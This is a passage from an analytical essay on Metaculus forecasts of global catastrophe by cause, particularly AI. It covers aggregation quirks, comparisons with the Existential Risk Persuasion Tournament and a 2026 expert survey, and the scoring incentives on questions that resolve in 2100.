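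Overlap between causes could explain about half of the excess over 100 percent. Suppose the overall risk is 33 percent and the seven causes occur independently, in the proportions shown in the community column. More than one catastrophe could then occur, so a consistent forecaster's shares would total about 117 percent. Catastrophes that fit two questions would raise the total further.

The total can also rise because different people answer each question. Suppose 100 people answer every cause question, give AI 20 percent and divide the remaining 80 among the other causes. Another 60, who follow only AI, answer just the AI question and say 70 percent. The average AI share is then 39 percent, and the averages for all causes add up to 119 percent, although each forecaster's own answers are consistent.

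Medians need not add up to 100 percent either, but this can't fully explain the excess, because the means also added up to more than 100 percent. In September 2024 the mean answers were 40.2 percent for AI, 29.4 for biotechnology and 18.5 for climate, or about 88 percent in total. Half of the forecasts on nuclear war were at or above the median of 27 percent, so the nuclear mean must have been at least 13.5 percent. Adding this and the equivalent minimums for "other risks", natural pandemics and nanotechnology brings the total to at least 118 percent, provided that the means and medians weight forecasts similarly. The true total was almost certainly higher, since this minimum assumes that everyone in the lower half answered zero.

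A single multiple-choice question would remove the problem, because forecasters would have to lower the probability of another cause before raising AI's. But Metaculus recommends that format only when exactly one option must occur, so it would suit a question about the cause of the first catastrophe but not one about every catastrophe up to 2100.

### Why the Metaculus Prediction shares fall short

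The Metaculus Prediction pushed answers away from 50 percent, which is called extremising. Nearly all the shares in the series are below 50, so this tended to lower them, and it can greatly reduce their total. Squaring the odds of each community share in the table, a strong form of extremising, reduces the total from 132 to 57 percent.

That is the same total as in June 2022, but partly by luck, since the individual shares differ. Squaring gives 21 percent for AI and 0.4 percent for climate, compared with 18 percent and 3 percent in the Metaculus Prediction. The real formula also weighted forecasters by their records, and according to Tamay's essay it extremised more when many forecasters with strong records agreed. The estimate for an unlikely cause on which they agreed would then shrink more than the estimate for AI, on which opinions differ.

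By September 2023, the implied climate risk in Besiroglu's table had fallen to 0.00 percent, which means it was below 0.005 percent before rounding. The AI risk alone was 6.16 percent, so the overall risk was at least that high, and climate's share of it was at most about 0.08 percent. Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1 percent, so unless the zero is an error in the table, the aggregate forecast for climate's share was lower than any forecaster could enter.

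Extremising alone would be unlikely to produce such a low number. With a power of 1.5, it lowers a pooled answer of 5 percent to 1.2 percent and an answer of 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The forecasters with the most weight had probably given climate a much lower probability than the community's median of about 5 percent.

When questions are linked, the result also depends on whether one extremises the answer to each question or the answer to a single question about the final outcome. Suppose three linked questions each have an answer of 30 percent, which gives a product of 2.7 percent. Extremising each answer with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 22 percent, and the product becomes about 1 percent. If one instead asks directly about the final outcome and extremises a pooled answer of 2.7 percent by the same power, the result is less than 0.5 percent. The amount of extremising that works well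 for single questions therefore has no clear meaning for a product of several.

### What rescaling does to AI

Rescaling reverses which aggregate has the higher AI share. The raw share was 34 percent for the community and 18 percent for the Metaculus Prediction. After rescaling, it is 26 percent for the community and 32 percent for the Metaculus Prediction.

This isn't good evidence that forecasters with strong records worried more about AI relative to other dangers, because extremising and then rescaling increases the share of whichever cause is largest. Squaring the odds of the community shares and then rescaling them gives AI 37 percent, even if nobody's opinion changes.

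Rescaling the shares also narrows the gap between the two estimates of AI risk. If the community still put the overall risk of catastrophe at 24 percent when it gave AI a 34 percent share, its implied AI risk was 8.2 percent, compared with 3.1 percent in Besiroglu's table of June 2022. With rescaled shares, the figures are 6.2 and 5.4 percent. Most of the apparent disagreement about AI arose because the community's shares added up to far too much and those in Besiroglu's table to far too little.

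The gap between 6.16 and 13.2 percent shrinks in the same way. In September 2023 AI made up 49 percent of the summed risks in Besiroglu's table. If the overall answer was still near 17 percent, rescaling raises the AI risk from 6.16 to about 8 percent. For early 2025, rescaling lowers the community's AI share from 40 percent to between 30 and 33 percent, depending on the readings used for the other causes, and the AI risk from 13.2 percent to between 10 and 11 percent.

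Rescaling changes the newest answers only slightly. The community shares now total about 112 percent, so this lowers AI's share from 25 to 22 percent and the implied risk from 8.75 to 7.8 percent. The rescaled share was about 28 percent in September 2024, so it has fallen by five or six points since then, compared with ten for the raw share.

Rescaling is a rough correction because it treats all overlap as an error. If many catastrophes really would have two causes, it lowers AI's share too much. Even medians that add up to exactly 100 percent may not give sensible shares. Suppose three people give AI 10 percent and two other causes 45 percent each, while two people give AI 90 percent and the others 5 percent each. The medians are 10, 45 and 45, which add up to 100, but the average share for AI is 42 percent. Forecasters are more divided about AI than about any other cause, so its share is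 the most likely to be distorted in this way.

### Should forecasters with good records count for more?

If weighting by track record works on questions about 2100, the lower figures deserve more trust. Such weighting has worked a little better than the median on questions that have already resolved. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee analysed 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. The Metaculus Prediction was more accurate than the community prediction in most comparisons, though its advantage may be smaller on questions with many forecasters, such as the AI cause question and the overall question, which each have about 400 or more.

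In the same analysis, the employee recalculated the community prediction using only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the highest reputations on each question. These small groups almost always did worse than the whole crowd. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations also made the result slightly worse. The Metaculus Prediction had an advantage because it gave good forecasters more weight without discarding anyone, and probably also because it extremised.

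The Metaculus Prediction's advantage over the community prediction has been larger on questions about AI. *metaculus predictions are much better than low information* compares their Brier scores, on which lower is better. Over 1,735 resolved questions of all kinds, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.122 and the community prediction 0.127. On 64 AI questions, they scored 0.160 and 0.210, a difference ten times as large. The AI sample is small, and many of its questions concerned related developments, but the result is the best direct argument for preferring Besiroglu's lower figures.

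Others think the difference in accuracy is too small to matter. A commenter in *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different from the Metaculus* cites logarithmic scores of 0.438 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.426 for the community prediction, where higher is better. The commenter would give either aggregate little weight on AI risk and prefers a selected group of high performers who have studied the subject. The commenter guesses that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters have done as much work on the topic as reading one long report. The poor results of small groups on Metaculus don't refute the case for a selected group, because those forecasters had not worked together or prepared specifically for the questions.

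A larger difficulty is that all these scores come from questions that resolved within a few years. Besiroglu warns in his essay that there is "little evidence" that the skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead. Dickens cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on long-range forecasters, and an analysis in which Metaculus forecasts became less accurate as the time to resolution grew. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that weighting by track record can substantially improve accuracy, but calls extending it to long-horizon questions "an open problem".

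The XPT gives some evidence that a good general record can mislead on AI. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters, who have proven records on other questions, and some of them experts in the risks concerned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI progress the superforecasters did worse, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the scores language models actually reached on three tests:

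| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability. If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 17 to one. But all three reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are little more evidence than a single result, perhaps two or three to one. The experts were also too cautious, since they gave each outcome less than an even chance.

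These tests measure only whether forecasters expect AI to improve quickly, not whether they expect it to kill a tenth of humanity, but they are still relevant to the choice of aggregate. Dramatic events seldom happen within a year or two, so a forecaster who leans towards "no" will usually build a good record. Records on short questions can't show whether that habit, over 75 years, is sound judgement about rare disasters or a failure to allow for a technology that changes quickly.

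Extremising is harder to justify here than weighting. It is usually justified on the grounds that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, which hardly applies to these questions. Forecasters who consider an AI catastrophe in 2070 have mostly read the same arguments, so their agreement adds less. The most defensible aggregate would give good forecasters more weight without pushing the pooled answer away from 50 percent. Metaculus combined the two steps in one figure, so Besiroglu's tables don't show the effect of weighting alone.

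### Old figures in new places

Since November 2024, users have had no updated Metaculus Prediction to compare with the community's answers, and the tables Besiroglu published before then are now hard to read correctly. The current version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* puts the chance of near extinction from all causes at about 1.9 percent, but the entries in the September 2023 table directly above that sentence add up to 3.66 percent, almost twice as much. The 1.9 percent comes from the June 2022 table, which totals 1.87 percent.

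Besiroglu published the post in February 2021 with a third set of numbers, which the page no longer contains, but the post now introduces the June 2022 table as the estimates from when Besiroglu "first posted this". An audio reading of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* by the Nonlinear Library, which turns forum posts into podcasts, preserves the February 2021 version. In that version, nuclear war and engineered pathogens are each more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and near extinction has a 2.34 percent chance.

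The Ragnarök questions also supplied the numbers for the Possible Worlds Tree, a website that shows humanity's possible futures as branches spreading from a centre, some ending in catastrophe and others in survival. Its designer wanted an alternative to the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close humanity supposedly is to midnight, and objected that the clock's seconds don't correspond to any probability.

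The designer first called it the X-Risk Tree, and a reader objected to the name. The branches show population falls of 10 and 95 percent. The risk of a 95 percent fall is an upper limit on the risk of extinction, but not on existential risk, which also includes disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing most people. The designer offered $100 for a better title and chose one that plays on Yggdrasil, the world tree of Norse myth.

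In a probability tree, each possible future sits on exactly one branch, so the shares of catastrophe assigned to different causes should total 100 percent, but the published shares do not. If the tree had 100 equally likely branches, the community's overall answer of 33 percent would mean that 33 of them end in catastrophe. The community's shares total 132 percent, which would require about 44 branches. With the Metaculus Predictions of June 2022, 17 branches would end in catastrophe, and seven of those would have no cause assigned.

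## Do the answers agree with other forecasts of the same events?

Michael Dickens argued in July 2025 that Metaculus forecasts of extreme risk seem to contradict each other. The Ragnarök answers implied a 12.16 percent chance of near extinction by 2100, or 3.66 percent with the Metaculus Prediction, while forecasters on another Metaculus question put the chance of human extinction by then at 0.3 percent. Their forecast had risen to 1 percent by November 2025. That question opened in 2017 and has about four times as many forecasters as the overall Ragnarök question.

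### Extinction and near extinction

A commenter replied to Dickens that the two forecasts concern different events. A forecaster can consistently think that if the population fell by 95 percent, some of the remaining people would survive. The forecasts would contradict each other only if extinction had a higher probability than near extinction, because a fall to zero is also a fall of at least 95 percent.

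The survival rate that would reconcile two answers is the proportion of near extinctions that stop short of extinction:

survival rate = 1 − P(extinction) / P(near extinction)

| Near extinction | Extinction | Survival rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12.16% (Dickens, community predictions) | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| 3.66% (Dickens, Metaculus Predictions) | 0.3% | 92% |
| 3.5% (the commenter) | 0.5% | 86% |
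| 3.5% (late 2025) | 1% | 71% |
| 5.7% (causes added up, mid-2026) | 1% | 82% |

The last row uses the extinction answer from November 2025.

Forecasters have also estimated the survival rate more directly. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) sets the starting point at 400 million people, just under 5 percent of today's population. In autumn 2025, 44 forecasters gave extinction a 22 percent chance, and another reading with the same number of forecasters was 29 percent. The survival rate is therefore 71 to 78 percent. Combining the 22 percent with the overall answer and the 10 percent chance that a global catastrophe of any kind reaches near extinction gives:

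0.35 × 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.0077

That is a 0.8 percent chance of extinction, or 1 percent with the higher reading, which is close to the direct forecast. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the middle half of answers about extinction after such a fall ran from 8 to 50 percent. With the other two numbers unchanged, that range gives a 0.3 to 1.8 percent chance of extinction. The dates also differ slightly, since a population that fell below 400 million in 2095 could die out after 2100.

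The commenter's reply is less convincing for the figures Dickens quoted. If a near extinction had a 22 percent chance of leading to extinction, a 12.16 percent chance of near extinction would imply an extinction risk of 2.7 percent, nine times the 0.3 percent on the site. The forecasts were logically compatible only if humanity was far more likely to survive a near extinction than forecasters thought. Most of this conflict has since disappeared because the AI severity answer fell and the extinction answer rose.

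Forecasters also expect survivors to rebuild, though slowly. On Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million, how many* (2020), they estimated that it would take 1,300 years to return to a billion people. If the population falls below 400 million and humanity lasts the next 20 years, 28 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance of recovery to five billion by the year 3000.

### Extinction through AI

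Forecasters on lbiii's question gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cut the population below 5,000 before 2100, twice the chance given to extinction from any cause. Both forecasts could be right if at least half of those AI disasters left someone alive in 2100. That is optimistic for such a small group, since *Probability of AI caused disaster* cites a meta-analysis in which the median estimate of the smallest population that can sustain a species in the wild was 4,169. But if the disaster happened in the 2090s, the survivors might not have died out by 2100. Only 76 people answered the AI question, compared with about 1,700 for the extinction question, so a gap of one percentage point between the two groups is weak evidence that any individual is inconsistent.

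Forecasters on the AI question disagree much more among themselves. At an earlier point, when lbiii's question had 44 forecasters, the median was 1 percent and the mean was 19.1 percent. If half the forecasts were at or below 1 percent, the other half must have averaged at least 37 percent.

Whether the AI questions agree depends on whether one compares medians or means. In autumn 2024, the medians in the Ragnarök series implied a 7.5 percent chance of near extinction from AI, far above the median of 1 percent on lbiii's question about a fall in population below 5,000. The means give the opposite order. The mean AI share was about 40 percent and the mean severity answer 60 percent, so even a mean of 50 percent for the overall chance of catastrophe would imply only a 12 percent risk of near extinction, compared with 19.1 percent for the more extreme fall below 5,000. Multiplying averages understates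 the risk when the same people give high answers throughout, which could explain part of the reversal. The small group on lbiii's question may also have included more people who expect AI to kill everyone.

### Risk by the arrival date of general AI

Forecasts of existential risk from AI are much higher than the extinction forecast or the risk implied by the series. In autumn 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) put the risk at 50 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28 percent for the 2030s, 16 percent for 2040 to 2059 and 15 percent for the rest of the century. Early in 2025, the answers for the last two periods were 12 and 8 percent. Forecasters still thought a late arrival would be safer, but by a smaller margin than before.

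These answers combine with the expected arrival date to give a rough overall risk. By autumn 2026 the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, more than two years earlier than in June, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The earliest quarter of the probability falls in the period with a 50 percent risk. The middle half falls in years with a risk of at least 28 percent, and the latest quarter has a risk of at least 15 percent if general AI arrives this century:

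0.25 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.30

The Ragnarök questions imply a risk of about 9 percent for an AI catastrophe. This figure and the higher one for existential catastrophe can both be right, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. But about seven in ten existential catastrophes would then have to fall outside the series' definition because they killed too few people, killed them too slowly or came after 2100. To fit the 1 percent forecast for extinction by 2100, about 97 percent of them would have to leave survivors at the end of the century. Dickens called the arrival-date answers "definitely not consistent" with the extinction forecast. The two are logically compatible, but the gap is harder to explain than the one with the Ragnarök questions, because forecasters would have to believe that mostly bloodless takeovers account for nearly all of it.

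Other forecasters on the site expect people to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). On *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), they put the chance of extinction at 7 percent in early 2025, 2 percent that October and 1 percent in autumn 2026, with 168 forecasters. The forecast fell even as AGI came to seem closer. On a related question, 41 people put the human population five years after AGI at 8.79 billion, with a lower quartile of 8.4 billion, which is slightly more than the number of people alive today.

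### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a comparison by cause with people outside Metaculus. It ran from June to October 2022 and asked for the probability that more than 10 percent of humans would die within five years. The table compares the XPT medians with the risks implied by the Ragnarök series. The implied risks for June 2022 come from Besiroglu's table, and the latest ones are based on community predictions.

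| Cause | XPT superforecasters | XPT domain experts | Ragnarök, June 2022 | Ragnarök, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 3.06% | 8.75% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 1.87% | 7.7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 2.21% | 8.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.51% | 3.2% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 17% | 35% |

A dash means there is no figure. The two pathogen figures add up to 1.8 percent for all biological risk. They come from a survey conducted after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried that discussing pathogens in detail could spread dangerous information.

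The tournament counted deaths rather than the net fall in population. A forecaster with the same beliefs would give a slightly higher answer when counting deaths, so this difference can't explain why the superforecasters gave lower totals.

Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared them with Besiroglu's Metaculus figure of 3.99 percent from February 2021. By the month the tournament began, that figure had fallen to 3.06 percent, from about 1.9 times the superforecasters' figure to about 1.4 times. Hadshar also quoted 1.9 percent for near extinction in a table row about extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The footnote gives the 95 percent threshold for near extinction, but a reader who compares only the numbers would miss the difference.

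### AI's rank among the causes

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The domain experts ranked AI first, and AI also came first in Besiroglu's June 2022 table. However, the experts' AI figure comes from 30 specialists and their nuclear figure from only 13, so the two figures reflect the judgements of different groups. Those figures also add up to the experts' 20 percent total, which leaves nothing for disease unless the causes overlap.

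The ranking is clearer for extinction. Superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.38 percent from AI and 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons, a ratio of about five to one. The experts' figures in the Forecasting Research Institute results were 3 percent for AI and 0.55 percent for nuclear weapons, or between five and six to one. The experts' figure for AI is about eight times the superforecasters', yet the two groups give nearly the same ratio. The ratio is similar in the Ragnarök series, where AI is almost seven times as likely as nuclear war to cause near extinction. AI's first place among causes of the worst disasters is therefore much better supported than its narrow lead among causes of a 10 percent fall in population.

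The reason is also the same in each case: forecasters think an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing extinction risk by catastrophe risk gives that chance as 18 percent for AI among superforecasters and 25 percent among experts, compared with 2 and 7 percent for nuclear weapons. The pattern was even sharper in an older survey, taken at the 2008 Oxford conference. According to Hadshar, participants gave superintelligent AI a 5 percent chance of killing a billion people by 2100 and the same 5 percent chance of causing extinction. Taken at face value, those answers imply that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The Ragnarök forecasters give such a disaster only a 30 percent chance of killing even 95 percent of people.

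The tournament and Metaculus forecasts for pathogens differ in both the size of the risks and their ranking. Superforecasters in the tournament rated natural pathogens slightly more dangerous than engineered ones, while Metaculus forecasters rated engineered organisms much more dangerous.

Tournament participants also divided money among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. When they had to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin but didn't think it deserved the largest overall budget.

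### Why the levels differ so much

Superforecasters and experts had four months to persuade each other but hardly changed their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, across the tournament, people who gave a higher risk for AI usually gave higher risks for nuclear weapons and pathogens too. A general tendency towards high or low numbers would raise or lower all of a person's forecasts together and leave the ratios between causes largely unchanged, as happened with AI and nuclear weapons.

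The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than their opinions do. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks, but nobody had tested this. Metaculus collects only percentages, so its extinction forecasts may be too high.

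The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of experts dropped out, against 19 percent of superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The five experts who best predicted other people's answers gave an AI catastrophe only a 3 percent chance, close to the superforecasters' estimate, but five people are too few to overturn the 12 percent figure.

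The superforecasters' AI figure was low partly because they doubted that general AI would arrive in time. Those who answered the final survey gave a median 0.225 percent risk of extinction from AI by 2100, or 1 percent if general AI arrived by 2070. If their catastrophe forecast rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13 percent to about 9 percent, the same as the latest risk implied by the Ragnarök series. This is only a guess, because the final survey did not ask about catastrophe. But forecasters now expect general AI much sooner than 2070, so the superforecasters' 2022 number is probably out of date.

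### A forecast from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer forecast that uses the same threshold. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of people within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI would still be only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

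Their forecasts can also be compared with the series over time. On Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it* (2019), the middle half of the probability ran from July 2029 to December 2050. Multiplying the implied risk of 8.75 percent by the probability before each date gives the last row of this table:

| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
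|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ragnarök, with the date question | 2.2% (July 2029) | 6.6% | 8.75% |

The Ragnarök figure for 2100 is close to the experts' forecast for rapid progress, but Metaculus forecasters expect the danger much earlier. They place three-quarters of the century's AI risk before 2051, while the 2026 experts place half of it before 2050 and the tournament's superforecasters about a third. The Metaculus answers also imply a 2.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by July 2029, which is more than twice the experts' figure for 2030, even when the experts assume rapid progress.

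The forecasts disagree most about causes other than AI. The experts gave a 15 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids mixing different people's answers in a single share. The median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. In the same month, the AI share in the Ragnarök series was 25 percent, lower than in either scenario.

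The two groups give similar AI risks but very different AI shares, because the overall risk estimate on Metaculus is more than twice as high. Subtracting the AI risk from the overall risk leaves about 26 percentage points for other dangers in the Metaculus series and 5 in the experts' rapid-progress forecast. The same subtraction leaves about 7 points for the tournament's superforecasters and 8 for its experts. Subtracting medians is rough, but that can't explain such a large gap.

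Some of the difference in shares may come from how catastrophes are classified. Experts who gave AI a large part of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. But classification doesn't change the total risk, so it doesn't explain the large gap between totals of 35 and 15 percent.

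## Do forecasters have reason to answer well when the questions close in 2100?

In a comment on jzima's question about human extinction before 2100, a user argued, half in jest, that a forecaster who gives extinction the lowest possible probability will either earn points in 2100 or be dead. Forecasters on the Ragnarök questions could reason the same way. A logarithmic score rewards honesty only if people value their points equally whatever the outcome.

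### Points that nobody collects

Suppose a forecaster knows that a disaster that would kill everyone has a 10 percent chance of happening. The table gives the Baseline scores for three forecasts and the average score the forecaster should expect from each.

| Forecast | Score if the disaster happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if both outcomes count | Average if points count only without a disaster |
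|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −232 | +85 | +53 | +76 |
| 1% | −564 | +99 | +32 | +89 |
| 0.1% | −897 | +100 | 0 | +90 |

If points count in both outcomes, the honest answer has a much higher expected score. If the forecaster ignores the outcome in which everyone dies, the loss of 897 points no longer matters, and the best answer is 0.1 percent, the lowest Metaculus accepts. That answer gains only about 14 points over an honest 10 percent, which already scores well when nothing happens.

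Most disasters would leave some forecasters alive. Let q be the true probability of the disaster and s the chance of being able to collect points after it, relative to the chance without it. The forecast with the highest expected value is then:

qs / (qs + 1 − q)

The best forecast is the probability of the disaster among only the futures in which the forecaster can collect. If q, the probability across all futures, is 10 percent, the best forecast is 5.3 percent when half of forecasters could still collect after the disaster, and 0.6 percent when one in 20 could.

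### Which questions are most exposed

A catastrophe that just meets the overall question's threshold would leave 90 percent of people alive, so forecasters have little reason to understate the risk. Someone who believed the latest community answer of 35 percent would get the best expected score by entering 33 percent. The incentive to understate is stronger if the catastrophe is deadlier or also destroys Metaculus. If only half of forecasters could still collect their scores after a catastrophe, the best entry would be 21 percent.

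Metaculus will score the cause questions only if a catastrophe happens, so a forecaster has to survive one to collect points for either answer. This changes which forecast has the highest expected score only if some causes are deadlier than others. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a catastrophe would be caused by AI, and expects a 60 percent chance of surviving an AI catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of surviving any other kind. They would survive an AI catastrophe in 15 percent of catastrophic futures and another kind in 60 percent, so their best forecast is 15/75, or 20 percent.

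The severity questions give forecasters a much stronger incentive to answer too low, because a yes means that at least 95 percent of people have died. Consider a forecaster who thinks an AI catastrophe would have a 30 percent chance of killing that many, and who expects to survive 5 percent of such near extinctions and 80 percent of milder AI catastrophes. If they care only about their score in outcomes they survive, their best entry is 2.6 percent.

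Most forecasters on Tamay's AI severity question evidently don't enter the minimum regardless of their beliefs. When the question had 241 forecasters, the lower quartile was 13 percent, so about three-quarters of the forecasts, by weight, were at least that high. But a minority who did so could still distort the result. If they had made up a fifth of the weight, the median of the honest forecasts would have been about 61 percent instead of the published 45, assuming an even spread between the median and the upper quartile.

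### When the points arrive

The joke also leaves out the timing. Metaculus can resolve the overall question yes as soon as a catastrophe has met the criteria, but it can't resolve it no until 2100. A forecaster who is 50 today will almost certainly die before receiving points for a correct no, but might live to receive them for a correct yes. A forecaster who cared only about points received in their lifetime would therefore do best to enter 99.9 percent, the opposite of the forecast in the joke.

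Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives a smaller example of this problem. In it, ten five-year questions each have a 50 percent chance of resolving yes this week, and otherwise resolve no after five years. Someone who says 99 percent on all ten looks very accurate next week, when five have resolved yes, and very inaccurate five years later, when the other five resolve no. Metaculus therefore assigns each question to a medal period that covers its whole scheduled life, even if it closes early. As a result, forecasters can't earn an accuracy medal from the Ragnarök questions before the end of the century.

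Even accurate forecasters would also score low if a question resolved yes early, because Metaculus averages scores over the question's full scheduled life and counts the time after resolution as zero. If a catastrophe happened in 2036, about 18 years into the overall question's 81-year life, a forecaster who had said 99.9 percent from the first day would get about 22 points out of a possible 100.

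Question writers and commenters can earn medals long before 2100. A question counts towards the annual question-writing medals in every year that it attracts forecasters, and comments earn medals for the upvotes they receive. Metaculus therefore rewards people now for drawing attention to a question about 2100, but not for answering it accurately.

### One chance in 10,000

Linch Zhang, who had been one of Metaculus' most active users, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the joke was a reason not to defer blindly to the site on long-term questions. Zhang thought at least some forecasters took such comments seriously or were flippant about finding accurate answers.

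Another commenter replied that points in 2100 are worth almost nothing to anyone forecasting today. The commenter put the chance that Metaculus will still exist at 6 percent, the chance that a given user will be alive at 1 percent, and the chance that a surviving user will still care at 15 percent:

0.06 × 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.00009

That is about one in 10,000. The 1 percent came from a quick look at life tables. The 6 percent came from "anthropic reasoning", probably the rule that something that has lasted *a* years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting another *t* years. Metaculus was about five years old at the time and 2100 was 79 years away, which gives 5/84, or 6 percent. The same rule would now give about 13 percent.

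In the example above, cheating gains 14 points, so with a one-in-10,000 chance of caring about them, the expected gain is about 0.0014 points. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that. Zhang thought users were somewhat more likely to be alive than the life tables suggest, because large developments could affect many people's survival at once. If their chance of being alive were 10 percent instead of 1, their chance of caring about the points would be about one in 1,100, and they would still gain almost nothing by cheating.

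The same calculation shows that forecasters get almost no reward for effort. A forecaster who carelessly enters 30 percent when the true probability is 10 percent should expect 36 points instead of 53, but after the same discount the loss is less than two-thousandths of a point. The reply therefore shows that forecasters lose nothing by answering honestly, but not that the score gives them a reason to answer carefully. Anyone who spends an evening on these questions must be motivated by curiosity, public spirit or concern for their reputation.

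Some users may still forecast to win points. A second very active forecaster thought that several of the people who talked about betting low weren't joking, and that they cared more about feeling "smart" for gaming the system than about the consequences of bad forecasts. Nobody has measured how common this is. The commenter who made the estimate accepted that the argument for cheating is stronger on questions that close sooner, where users can expect to receive their points. That commenter wanted the community to treat such cheating as a kind of defection, but worried that discussing it would give more people the idea.

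### Little feedback and little practice

Zhang's other criticisms, from 2020, apply even if no one cheats. Forecasters on questions about existential risk get almost no feedback, so they can't learn from their mistakes. By one count, Metaculus had only eight questions on which anyone could check a forecast made five years before the outcome. Zhang also thought people were very poorly calibrated on these risks, partly because they had little practice with small probabilities.

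Forecasters need a long time to get that practice. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated questions should expect one to resolve yes. If the true rate were 3 percent, they would still have about a one-in-five chance of seeing at most one yes, and could easily conclude that they were well calibrated.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the higher logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overestimate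 rare disasters by a factor of thousands and still have an excellent record.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events makes the small difference in skill hard to detect. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent. By a rough calculation, about 1,100 such events, or 100,000 questions in all, would be enough to tell them apart. Few people will ever answer that many, so the criticism still holds, but mainly for very small probabilities. A record of a few hundred questions can show whether someone's forecasts of 35 percent are too high in general, though not whether any skill it shows carries over to catastrophes.

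Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite if the event happens. They suggest that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose the higher end, though they say more precisely in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, the mean is 3.7 percent and the median is 1 percent. The mean is the probability that follows from that person's beliefs, so entering 3.7 percent doesn't distort the forecast.

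Zhang believed that one of their own comments had changed the community's estimates by about 10 percent, although it "wasn't a very insightful comment" by the standards of effective altruists. If that is right, many forecasters had not thought much about the question before they read it. Comments are supposed to change minds, but when one comment changes many people's forecasts, those forecasts provide less independent evidence than the same number made separately.

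Zhang concluded that in 2020 there was no strong reason to expect Metaculus to do better on existential risk than a group of well-read effective altruists. Zhang also took seriously the argument that Metaculus's errors are easy to see because it publishes its numbers, while other sources may have larger errors that nobody can check.

### What has changed since 2020

When Zhang wrote, forecasters could not give a probability below 1 percent or above 99 percent. Metaculus has since moved those limits to 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The old floor affected the extinction question most. In about 2021 that question's community prediction was 1 percent, so roughly half of the forecasts, by weight, must have been at or near the lowest answer allowed. The July 2025 median of 0.3 percent would have been impossible under the old floor.

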